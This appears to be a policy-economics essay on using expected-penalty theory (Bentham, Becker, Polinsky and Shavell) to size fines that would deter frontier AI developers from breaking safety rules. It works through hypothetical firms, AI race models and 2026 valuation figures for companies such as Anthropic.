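# Deterring frontier AI developers with expected penalties

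## The expected-penalty rule and the companies it is applied to

According to the simplest form of expected-penalty theory, people and firms break a rule when the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. Economists have used the theory to explain offences committed for profit, such as price fixing and tax evasion. Lawmakers can also use it to work out how large a fine must be to make a breach unprofitable.

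The theory matters for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments have begun to impose safety rules on them, backed by fines. But investors value some of these companies at more than $1 trillion, and a lead over rivals may be worth hundreds of billions. A fine that would ruin an ordinary firm could be small compared with what a frontier developer gains by breaking the rules.

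### The rule

The basic idea is more than two centuries old. In *Of the Proportion between Punishments and Offences*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1789) gave legislators thirteen rules for setting punishments. The first is that a punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence, which includes any advantage the offender hopes for, not only money. Otherwise, the offender goes ahead and the punishment achieves nothing. But the profit is usually more certain than the punishment, and it usually comes sooner. Bentham's seventh rule, which already states the modern theory in words, therefore increases the punishment in proportion to its uncertainty, and his eighth increases it again for delay.

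A footnote in the same chapter describes what happens when a penalty does not depend on the size of the gain. Some Anglo-Saxon laws set a fixed fine for killing, 200 shillings for a peasant and 7,200 for the king. An heir could therefore kill the king, inherit the treasury, and pay the fine to himself. Bentham thought the newest laws of his own time repeated the mistake wherever they fixed the punishment while the possible profit had no limit.

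The economist Gary Becker (1968, reprinted 1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned the idea into mathematics. He presented this as a revival of Bentham and of Cesare Beccaria, an Italian writer of the same century. Despite the title, he meant the analysis to cover all violations, including white-collar offences and traffic violations. In his model a person commits an offence if the expected utility (roughly, how much the person values the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is) exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. With probability p the offender is convicted and keeps the income from the offence, Y, minus the punishment, f. With probability 1 − p the offender keeps all of Y. The expected utility of the offence is therefore:

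EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

The formula becomes much simpler for a risk-neutral offender, meaning one who cares only about the average result. To such an offender a 25% chance of losing $80 is exactly as bad as losing $20 for certain. The function U then drops out, and the right-hand side reduces to Y − pf. If Y counts only what the offender gains over and above obeying the law, the offence pays whenever Y is greater than pf. Written for a firm, the condition for breaking the rule is:

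g > p × s

Here g is the gain from violation: what the firm expects to be worth if it breaks the rule, minus what it expects to be worth if it complies, before any sanction. The sanction probability, p, is the chance that an authority detects the violation, attributes it to the firm, proves it and actually punishes it. The sanction itself is s, in money, and p × s is the expected penalty. Dividing both sides by p gives the size of sanction that deters:

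s > g / p

To deter a violation, a sanction that is certain only has to exceed the gain from it. If one violation in four is sanctioned, the sanction has to be more than four times the gain, and if one in a hundred is, more than a hundred times.

Becker asked the broader question of how much enforcement a society should pay for, and his answer included a famous argument for high fines and rare detection. He also applied the theory to firms in a cartel, where the "offender" is a member that undercuts the agreed price and the cartel has to catch and punish it.

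### The companies and their violations

Only a handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful AI systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) lists the biggest AI-focused companies as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), SpaceX (which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026), and the older companies Google, Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

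Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion that day. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put its value at $1.3 trillion at the close. The share price did not fall nearly far enough to explain the gap, so the two reports must count the shares differently, and "over $1 trillion" is the safest reading. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar told the Associated Press that the companies are "burning through cash to win the AI race".

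Revenue also differs widely between the leaders and other developers. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, projected annual revenue from each company's recent pace at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Most other companies that do little except develop models were below $1 billion a year in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. A penalty has to deter both kinds of company, though they have very different amounts to lose.

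A violation, for a frontier developer, is a breach of a binding safety rule. It could take several forms:

- The developer exceeds a compute threshold. This is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. The developer trains a model past that point without doing what the rule requires there, or past a ceiling that the rule forbids anyone to cross.
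- It trains in secret, so that no authority knows the model exists.
- It ignores its own published safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Breaking such a promise is a violation only where the law makes the promise binding.
- It conceals an incident that it had a duty to report, such as the theft of a model or a model's escape from the developer's control.

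### Firm A and Firm B

Firm A, an established developer, and Firm B, a start-up, are hypothetical companies. Both want to be first to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The winner's prize is worth $1 trillion, and a losing firm is worth nothing. Each firm can raise its chance of winning by two percentage points by breaking a safety rule.

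| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual turnover | $50 billion | none |
| Chance of winning if it complies | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of winning if it violates | 22% | 2% |
| Expected worth if it complies | $200 billion | $0 |
| Expected worth if it violates | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Gain from violation (g) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Sanction needed at p = 25% | above $80 billion | above $80 billion |

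The last row is g / p, or $20 billion divided by 0.25, which gives $80 billion. At that sanction, either firm is indifferent between violating and complying. If the law sets the sanction at $60 billion, the expected penalty is $15 billion, and either firm gains $5 billion on average by violating. At $100 billion, the expected penalty is $25 billion, and violating loses the firm $5 billion on average.

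The required sanction of $80 billion is 1.6 times Firm A's annual revenue, and Firm B has no revenue. The sanction is the same for both because the inequality does not include firm size. The inputs are crude. Second place in a real race would probably be worth a good deal, and nobody can measure a two-point change in the chance of winning. If the violation added only one point, the required sanction would halve to $40 billion, which is still very large.

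The same rule is much easier to satisfy in ordinary regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example from India's data protection law. A company saves 10 crore (100 million) rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 250 crore and a loss of reputation worth another 100 crore. With a 15% chance that a breach happens and leads to a sanction, not complying costs 52.5 crore on average, five times the saving. Compliance remains the better choice at any probability above 2.9%. Deterring Firm A at that probability would take a sanction of about $700 billion. The difference comes almost entirely from g, because the Indian company saves the cost of compliance, whereas Firm A gains a share of a trillion-dollar prize.

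### What the rule assumes

The inequality rests on five assumptions. Each is doubtful for frontier developers, and later sections relax them in turn.

- A single decision-maker weighs the gain against the penalty and bears both. In a real company, executives, engineers and shareholders may each stand to win or lose different things.
- The firm knows the sanction probability. Becker did not require perfect knowledge, but the firm needs some estimate to act on. The probability may also depend on what the firm does. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models companies that train their own AI on the outputs of a rival's, and there the chance of detection rises with the amount copied. A finite penalty is then enough to deter copying completely, as long as detection is reliable.
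- Money measures everything that the firm cares about. The psychologist Tom Tyler held, against the economists, that people obey laws mainly because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets the two accounts side by side, although it tests them on AI agents and not on companies.
- The firm pays promptly. A sanction that arrives years later weighs less, which is why Bentham wrote his eighth rule.
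- The firm can pay in full. Firm A loses the race 78% of the time even if it violates, and Firm B loses 98% of the time. A losing firm is worth nothing, so it is unclear where the $80 billion would come from.

### Why companies seemed easier to deter than people

Bentham expected his rules to work best on offenders who want money, because he thought the desire for money was the passion "most given to calculation". In *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* (1982), the criminologists John Braithwaite and Gilbert Geis similarly argued that deterrence was doubtful for street crime but could be strong for corporate crime. Corporate offences are rarely impulsive. Companies plan for the future, worry about their reputations, and employ staff to gather the kind of information needed to estimate p, whereas most individuals have no idea how likely they are to be caught. Executives also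 have more to lose from a conviction than most street offenders do, including their jobs and their standing.

This claim about how companies respond to penalties is compatible with a great deal of corporate crime. Braithwaite and Geis cite earlier work concluding that businesses had regularly fixed prices in the correct belief that the benefits outweighed the costs. They also describe a $7 million fine on Ford for environmental violations. Ford had recovered within a few years from losing an estimated $250 million on one unsuccessful car, the Edsel, so its managers could presumably handle the fine too.

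The evidence available in 1982 was thin but encouraging. One study in the same review found that federal prosecutions of bread makers reduced price fixing, although the fines averaged only 0.3% of the colluding firms' annual sales. The deterrence seems to have come mostly from the private lawsuits that followed, in which customers could claim three times their losses. Another study found that deaths in American coal mines fell sharply after the laws of 1941 and 1969, which brought much more spending on enforcement, while a weak law of 1952 had no effect. Still, Braithwaite and Geis conceded that some of their colleagues' optimism might come from an untested assumption that rational companies must be deterrable.

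Later research has given that assumption less support. In *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, Yeager called it surprising how little anyone knows scientifically about deterring companies. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's evidence register, rates corporate deterrence strategies as ineffective. Its rating draws on a 2014 review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, who pooled five studies of laws, eighteen of regulatory policies and ten of punitive sanctions. None of the three had a significant effect on offending by companies. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) discusses a related finding that single strategies have little or no effect and that a mixture of interventions probably has the most.

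These results are weaker evidence against the rule than they look. The pooled studies were cross-sectional, comparing companies at one point in time, and regulators tend to go after the worst offenders. That alone could hide a real effect. More importantly, the inequality predicts that a sanction below g / p will not deter a firm, so we would expect a null result if most of the penalties were too small. We would also expect one if companies do not calculate in this way at all. A sanction above $80 billion might therefore deter Firm A if past penalties were simply too small, but raising the fine may change very little if companies do not make the calculation.

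## Two aims of a penalty: charging for harm and removing the gain

Economists use "deterrence" for two goals. A lawmaker may want to stop a violation altogether, in which case the sanction has to exceed g / p. Or the lawmaker may only want the firm to pay for the harm it causes, and will then accept the violation whenever the firm's gain exceeds the harm.

Charging for harm is the usual goal in the economics of law enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, put the best fine at the harm, h, divided by the probability of detection:

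s = h / p

On average the firm then pays p × h / p = h, so it violates if and only if its gain exceeds the harm. Polinsky and Shavell consider this ideal because they measure social welfare as everyone's gains minus the harms and the cost of enforcement. If each fine also costs the state an amount k to impose, they add k to the fine. This penalty is harm-based, whereas a gain-based penalty does not depend on h and only has to exceed g / p.

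### Where the two penalties agree and where they part

Suppose Firm A skips a required safety test, causing $1 trillion of expected harm to other people. Firm A gains $20 billion, and p is 25%. The harm-based penalty is $4 trillion (more than any developer could pay), and the gain-based penalty is anything above $80 billion. Under either penalty, Firm A would do better to run the test.

The two penalties differ for a paperwork breach. Suppose the law requires developers to register a large training run 90 days before it starts, and Firm A starts immediately and registers late. The harm is perhaps $10 million, mostly extra work for officials, but the head start is worth the same two percentage points, or $20 billion. The harm-based penalty is $40 million, of which Firm A pays $10 million on average, leaving it $19.99 billion ahead. The gain-based penalty is still above $80 billion, more than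 2,000 times as much.

A harm-based penalty can also be too small to deter a dangerous breach. If skipping a test adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion. That is less than Firm A's gain, so the firm could pay a penalty equal to the expected harm and still profit from skipping the test.

| | Test skipped, very large harm | Late registration | Test skipped, 1-in-1,000 disaster |
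| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm (h) | $1 trillion | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Gain from violation (g) | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Harm-based penalty (h / p) | $4 trillion | $40 million | $40 billion |
| Firm A's choice under it | complies | violates | violates |
| Gain-based penalty (more than g / p) | above $80 billion | above $80 billion | above $80 billion |
| Firm A's choice under it | complies | complies | complies |

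A fine of $80 billion for a late registration form looks absurd. Polinsky and Shavell accept that people may find a very high sanction for a slight harm unfair, and that the best sanction is then generally lower than the simple theory implies. But late registration may do more harm than it seems to, because an authority cannot inspect a training run it does not know about, which makes other violations harder to catch. If this adds enough expected harm, h rises above $10 million and the two penalties move closer together.

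### Which penalty survives a bad estimate

Regulators will have to guess at both the harm h and the gain g. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argued in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that mistakes about the gain are much more dangerous than mistakes about the harm. In their example, a person gains $1,000 from a harmful act and the court puts the gain at $950. If liability equals the estimated gain, the person makes $50 by going ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000.

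The same thing happens with Firm A on a larger scale. If a regulator estimates the firm's gain at $19 billion and sets the sanction at four times that, the expected penalty is $19 billion and violating still earns the firm $1 billion on average. A regulator who based the sanction on the $1 trillion harm could underestimate that harm by a factor of 40, at $25 billion, and still deter the firm.

Polinsky and Shavell also calculated the effect of an authority's mistakes on an imaginary population of a million people, whose possible gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. People knew in advance what mistakes the authority would make, and paid only if it judged that the harm from their act exceeded their gain. When the authority misjudged both gain and harm by up to $1, social welfare fell 32% below the ideal under gain-based liability, and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. Raising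 the maximum error about harm to $25 increased the loss under harm-based liability to only 4%.

This is a good argument against setting the sanction exactly at the estimated gain, but a poor one against gain-based penalties in general. At the end of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest adding a margin large enough to deter even if the estimate is too low. For example, doubling Firm A's sanction to $160 billion would allow for an estimate that missed half the gain.

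Harm-based penalties are also less robust for AI than these results suggest, because the results depend on harm being much larger than gain, which isn't true of the 1-in-1,000 disaster. If the true chance is instead 1 in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and the firm ought to run the test. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, but a harm-based penalty would have to be based on the correct one.

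### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew a similar line between two kinds of penalty. Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, complained that economists treat every law as a price list, while lawyers treat every law as a command backed by a threat. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of his article in the American Enterprise Institute's journal *Regulation*, sets out his alternative. A price is money that the state takes for something it permits. A sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. A harm-based penalty works like a price in this sense, and a gain-based penalty is an attempt at a sanction. (Cooter's "sanction" is narrower than s in the inequality, which can be either.)

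A firm facing a price pays slightly more when it does slightly more of something, whereas a sanction makes its costs jump as soon as it moves from permitted to forbidden conduct. Cooter assumed that this jump is usually more than enough to deter most people. If so, behaviour depends on where officials set the boundary, and moderate changes in the size of the sanction have little effect.

Frontier developers may not fit that assumption. Firm A still profits on average from the breach at any sanction below $80 billion, so it can treat the penalty as a price even though the breach is illegal.

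Cooter also proposed that officials should set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is best. They should set a standard and impose a sanction for violating it when they know what firms ought to do but cannot measure the harm in each case. Safety testing seems better suited to a sanction, because deciding which tests a developer should run before releasing a model is hard, but measuring the harm from one skipped test is much harder. Late registration is a better candidate for a price.

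### The case for efficient violations

A developer could object that some violations are good for everyone. Suppose a safety rule delays a model by a month, and having it a month earlier would give the public $50 billion in saved lives and economic output. If breaking the rule adds $10 billion of expected harm, the violation leaves the public $40 billion better off. A gain-based penalty would prevent the violation, and a harm-based penalty might too, since it charges the firm for the harm without crediting it for the benefit to others.

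The objection rests on the same reasoning as the h / p formula, so an economist cannot easily dismiss it. Complete deterrence can do harm. In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, the penalties that stop companies from copying a rival's model protect the rival but leave users worse off.

But the developer cannot count its own $20 billion as part of the benefit. If some firm would have won the race anyway, Firm A's extra two percentage points reduce its rivals' chances of winning by the same amount. The $20 billion is then a transfer between companies, and society gains only from the technology arriving earlier. The firm also has a strong reason to overestimate the benefits of speed and underestimate the risk.

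A more basic reply is that the firm has no right to make this trade for other people, even if its numbers are correct. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguished two ways the law can protect what someone has. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must get the owner's agreement, while under a liability rule they can take it without asking if they pay a value the state sets. A harm-based penalty gives the public only the second kind of protection. Firm A may expose everyone to a risk of disaster if it pays the official price, no matter what those people would have demanded to accept the risk. The fine normally goes to the state and not to them, and it cannot compensate anyone who dies.

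The developer can answer that patients who die waiting for a cure did not agree to the delay either. That is true, so someone has to decide on behalf of both groups. A legislature at least answers to both, and a firm that thinks a rule is too slow can ask for an exemption. The efficient-violation argument is therefore a decent reason to write better rules, with quick exemptions where delay is harmful. It is a weak reason to let each developer decide when to break the rules, especially if the harm would be large and irreversible, though it is stronger for violations such as late paperwork.

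### When parents paid to be late

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case in which a small fine made things worse, whereas the argument so far has assumed that a penalty that is too small is merely ineffective. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they did not. The contract mentioned no consequence for being late.

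For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four served as controls. Parents paid the fine with their monthly bill, normally 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 the centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
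| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled in the centres with the fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment in ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, mostly among families who had often been late before, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended.

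Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first assumes only that parents are selfish and rational. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, the centre might expel their child. They inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still believed this after it was cancelled.

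The other explanation, based on social norms, is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they still saw it as a service when the price fell to zero. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini found that people who earned a tiny payment for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who were paid nothing for correct answers.

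This result is hard to apply to frontier developers because the offence was trivial, every late parent was certain to pay, and the fine was much smaller than the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The effect may also depend on the setting, since people answering online surveys about a similar day-care said a fine would make them late less often.

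The norm explanation probably applies only partly here. Polinsky and Shavell note that large private gains often outweigh moral motives, and $20 billion is a very large gain. Norms may still matter, because companies consist of people. An engineer who would refuse to help break a safety law might go along if managers described the fine as a normal cost of doing business.

The explanation based on information applies better to AI developers, because it assumes only that a firm wants to know the worst that can happen. A developer facing a vague legal duty may worry that the government will shut it down if it goes too far. If a new law then sets a maximum fine of a few million dollars, and the firm believes that nothing else will follow, it will have less to fear than before. The day-care results are therefore a reason to avoid small fines that look like the whole punishment, but they provide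 very little evidence about the effect of a $100 billion fine.

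## What a developer stands to gain by breaking a rule

A sanction does not have to outweigh the whole trillion-dollar prize. Firm A has a 20% chance of winning even if it complies, and a violation adds only two percentage points. The gain from violation can be written as:

g = Δq × W + m

W, the prize, is how much more the firm is worth if it wins the race than if it loses, and Δq is the change in its chance of winning. The last term, m, is the ordinary profit from a violation, such as the money saved by skipping a safety test or an extra month of sales. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, developers that ignore safety gain in the same two ways, because they avoid the cost of precautions and move faster.

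For Firm A, Δq × W is 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. The example leaves out m, which would probably be small in comparison. Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for non-cash charges, was 10% in the first half of 2026. At that margin, Firm A would earn $5 billion a year, so an extra month would be worth about $0.4 billion.

Both Δq and W are very uncertain. The table shows the sanction needed (g / p) if p is 25% and m is zero.

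| Change in the chance of winning | Prize of $100 billion | Prize of $1 trillion | Prize of $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 points | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 point | $4 billion | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 2 points | $8 billion | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| 5 points | $20 billion | $200 billion | $2 trillion |
| 10 points | $40 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion |

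The largest sanction is 10,000 times the smallest. Δq also depends on which rule the developer breaks. Filing a form late might add a tenth of a point, while secretly training a much larger model might add ten points.

One way to estimate Δq is to work out how much time a violation saves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs whose odds of winning against each rival rise by about 8% for every month of head start. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a one-year lead raises one lab's chance to 55%. At that rate, Firm A would raise its chance from 20% to 22% by finishing about seven weeks sooner. However, Gan chose the 8% figure, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in the model would put half their computing power into research.

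Only relative speed matters here, so if every developer broke the same rule and saved the same seven weeks, no one's chances would change. But each would still have a reason to break it. Suppose Firm A's rivals cheat. If Firm A complies, its chance falls to 18%, and if it cheats too, its chance stays at 20%. Cheating is then worth two percentage points, or $20 billion, even though it only preserves Firm A's old position.

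### How cutting safety buys speed

The best-known model of this incentive comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

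A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The e stands for "enmity", but it can also represent the financial loss when a rival wins. A company that would be worth nothing if it lost has e = 1, and one that would keep half the value of winning has e = 0.5.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, the effects are:

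- Its chance of winning rises by ε / μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a benefit of ε × s × e / μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1 / n, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε / n.

Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that number is above 1. More rivals make the teams less careful because the cost shrinks while the benefit stays the same. A team that rarely wins rarely suffers from its own shortcuts. This is Firm B's position, since it loses 98% of the time even if it violates.

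Disaster usually becomes more likely when developers know more about each other. Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead by D. The runner-up can catch up only by setting its own safety to s − D. It gets s − D if it does this and wins, and s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win, so it will try if s is greater than D / e. The leader therefore cuts its safety to D / e. If e = 1, meaning the runner-up gets nothing when the leader wins, a lead of only 0.1 results in a 90% chance of disaster.

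The formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than safety cuts (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

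The teams in this model face no law, and only the fear of ruining their own prize restrains them. That fear is a weak restraint on Firm A. If skipping a test gains the firm $20 billion but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that leaves it worthless, the expected loss is 0.1% of $220 billion, or $0.22 billion. Self-interest alone would stop the firm from skipping the test only if the added risk exceeded 9%.

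The risk of catastrophe may restrain developers less than their own share of the harm suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every player equally, no matter who causes it, so the harm doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and letting a rival go first. Players may therefore race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off on average.

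The same paper suggests making the winner share the prize through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea using Armstrong's model. The clause would lower W rather than raise the sanction. If the winner had to give away half of the $1 trillion, the sanction needed to deter Firm A would fall from $80 billion to $40 billion.

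### Rivals who can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximising firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, they always race. If it is high, the leading firm eventually pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable.

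Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the race goes on for years, firms that can see each other can also slow down together. Armstrong finds that knowledge is dangerous, but each firm in that model chooses only once, so knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. Frontier developers release models often and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably more realistic for most of the race. Armstrong's may fit the final stretch better, when a single secret training run could decide the outcome.

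Firms with about an even chance of winning seem to have the most to gain from breaking a rule. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries, in which a player's chance of winning depends on its lead and on whether it races or pauses. With the model's technological uncertainty set at 1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a 50% chance of winning to 53.7%. A player with a 90% chance gains 1.3 points, and one with a 1% chance gains less than 0.2. Firm B's jump from 0 to 2% is therefore a high estimate, unless the violation lets it enter the race, as stealing a leader's model might.

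Real people who fall behind do seem to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing "Safe" or one and a half steps by choosing "Unsafe", which also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had played it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

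This setback resembles a sanction that falls only on the winner. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played Unsafe, though the researchers had predicted it would. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to play Unsafe more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

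The researchers had not planned the analyses of opponents and race position in advance, and a game between individuals is very different from a company's decision. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the formula. If a developer breaks rules mainly because it thinks its rivals do, raising the expected penalty might change its behavior less than convincing it that they comply.

### What the prize appears to be worth

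Investors think the leading developers could become extremely valuable. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion as a private company (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*). It then sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

A valuation is not the prize, however. It averages over winning and losing, and it includes ordinary business that the company would keep if it lost. If a company is worth L when it loses, its value today is roughly L plus its chance of winning times W. Suppose investors value a developer at $1.5 trillion and give it a 30% chance of winning. The same valuation could then mean very different things:

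| Worth if it loses (L) | Implied prize (W) | Value of two extra points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $33 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $0 | $0 |

We can't tell from the share price alone which row is right. It would help to know how much a company's value changes when it gains or loses ground to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell about 4% after it reported slow growth for the third quarter, when it had struggled against OpenAI. People then expected the company to be valued at $1.8 trillion or more, so a 4% drop is over $70 billion. This is only a rough clue, because the news was also about demand for AI in general, and Mowshowitz thought traders already knew about much of the problem.

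Investors also do not decide whether to break a rule. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a required filing before selling shares to the public, describes a single share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. A separate trust can choose most of the directors. The people who hold these powers could value winning very differently from the market, especially if they also care about things other than money.

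Spending is better evidence of what developers believe. Tully found $630 billion of computing contracts in the filing. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, which is 27 times its revenue for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

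Anthropic's contracts for computing power make it worse for the company to fall behind. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers, whether or not it uses them, might be worth very little if its customers left, so the assumption that a losing firm is worth nothing is less extreme than it sounds. The contracts do not show that Anthropic is betting everything on winning a race, because much of the computing power will serve paying customers.

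Developers' own statements also suggest that the prize is large. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to build AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that AI able to design and train its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A lead of a few months might then grow, because the leader would have the best AI working on its next model, and a big enough lead could put the winner beyond the reach of the law.

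A company selling shares has a reason to make its prospects sound exciting, though it can also be sued for misleading investors. Its refusal to slow down unless its rivals do is more convincing evidence that it has a lot at stake. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of rival companies soon supported him. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down without the rest of the industry. Six companies signed an accord on safety audits at the White House that month, but Gan points out that it leaves them free to develop as fast as they like. These companies behave as if falling behind would be very costly, although we can't tell from their behavior whether the cost is $100 billion or $10 trillion.

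### The case for a smaller gain

So far, leads in AI have been short. Axios described Anthropic as the front-runner in June 2026 but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", and by the third quarter it was losing ground to OpenAI. Anthropic said in June that many other companies might match its Mythos models within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post. If rivals can catch up that fast, the winner's advantage is temporary.

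Suppose being ahead is worth an extra $100 billion a year in profit, but the lead lasts only six months. The lead is then worth $50 billion, and a violation that raises a developer's chance of taking it by two percentage points is worth $1 billion. If the probability of being sanctioned is 25%, a sanction above $4 billion would be enough to deter the violation.

Open-weight models could shorten a lead further. Anyone can download and run these models, so customers do not have to pay the original developer's price. If a free model does nearly the same job, the leader can charge only for the difference in quality. In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, because no lab can get ahead. Real releases come later and omit much, so they would weaken the incentive without removing it.

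The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 also suggests that some estimates of the prize were too high. Parekh described how the valuations discussed for Anthropic fell from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion within weeks. On November 10, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported a price range with a top valuation 30% below $2 trillion. If Firm A's prize also shrank by 30%, the sanction needed to deter it would fall from $80 billion to $56 billion.

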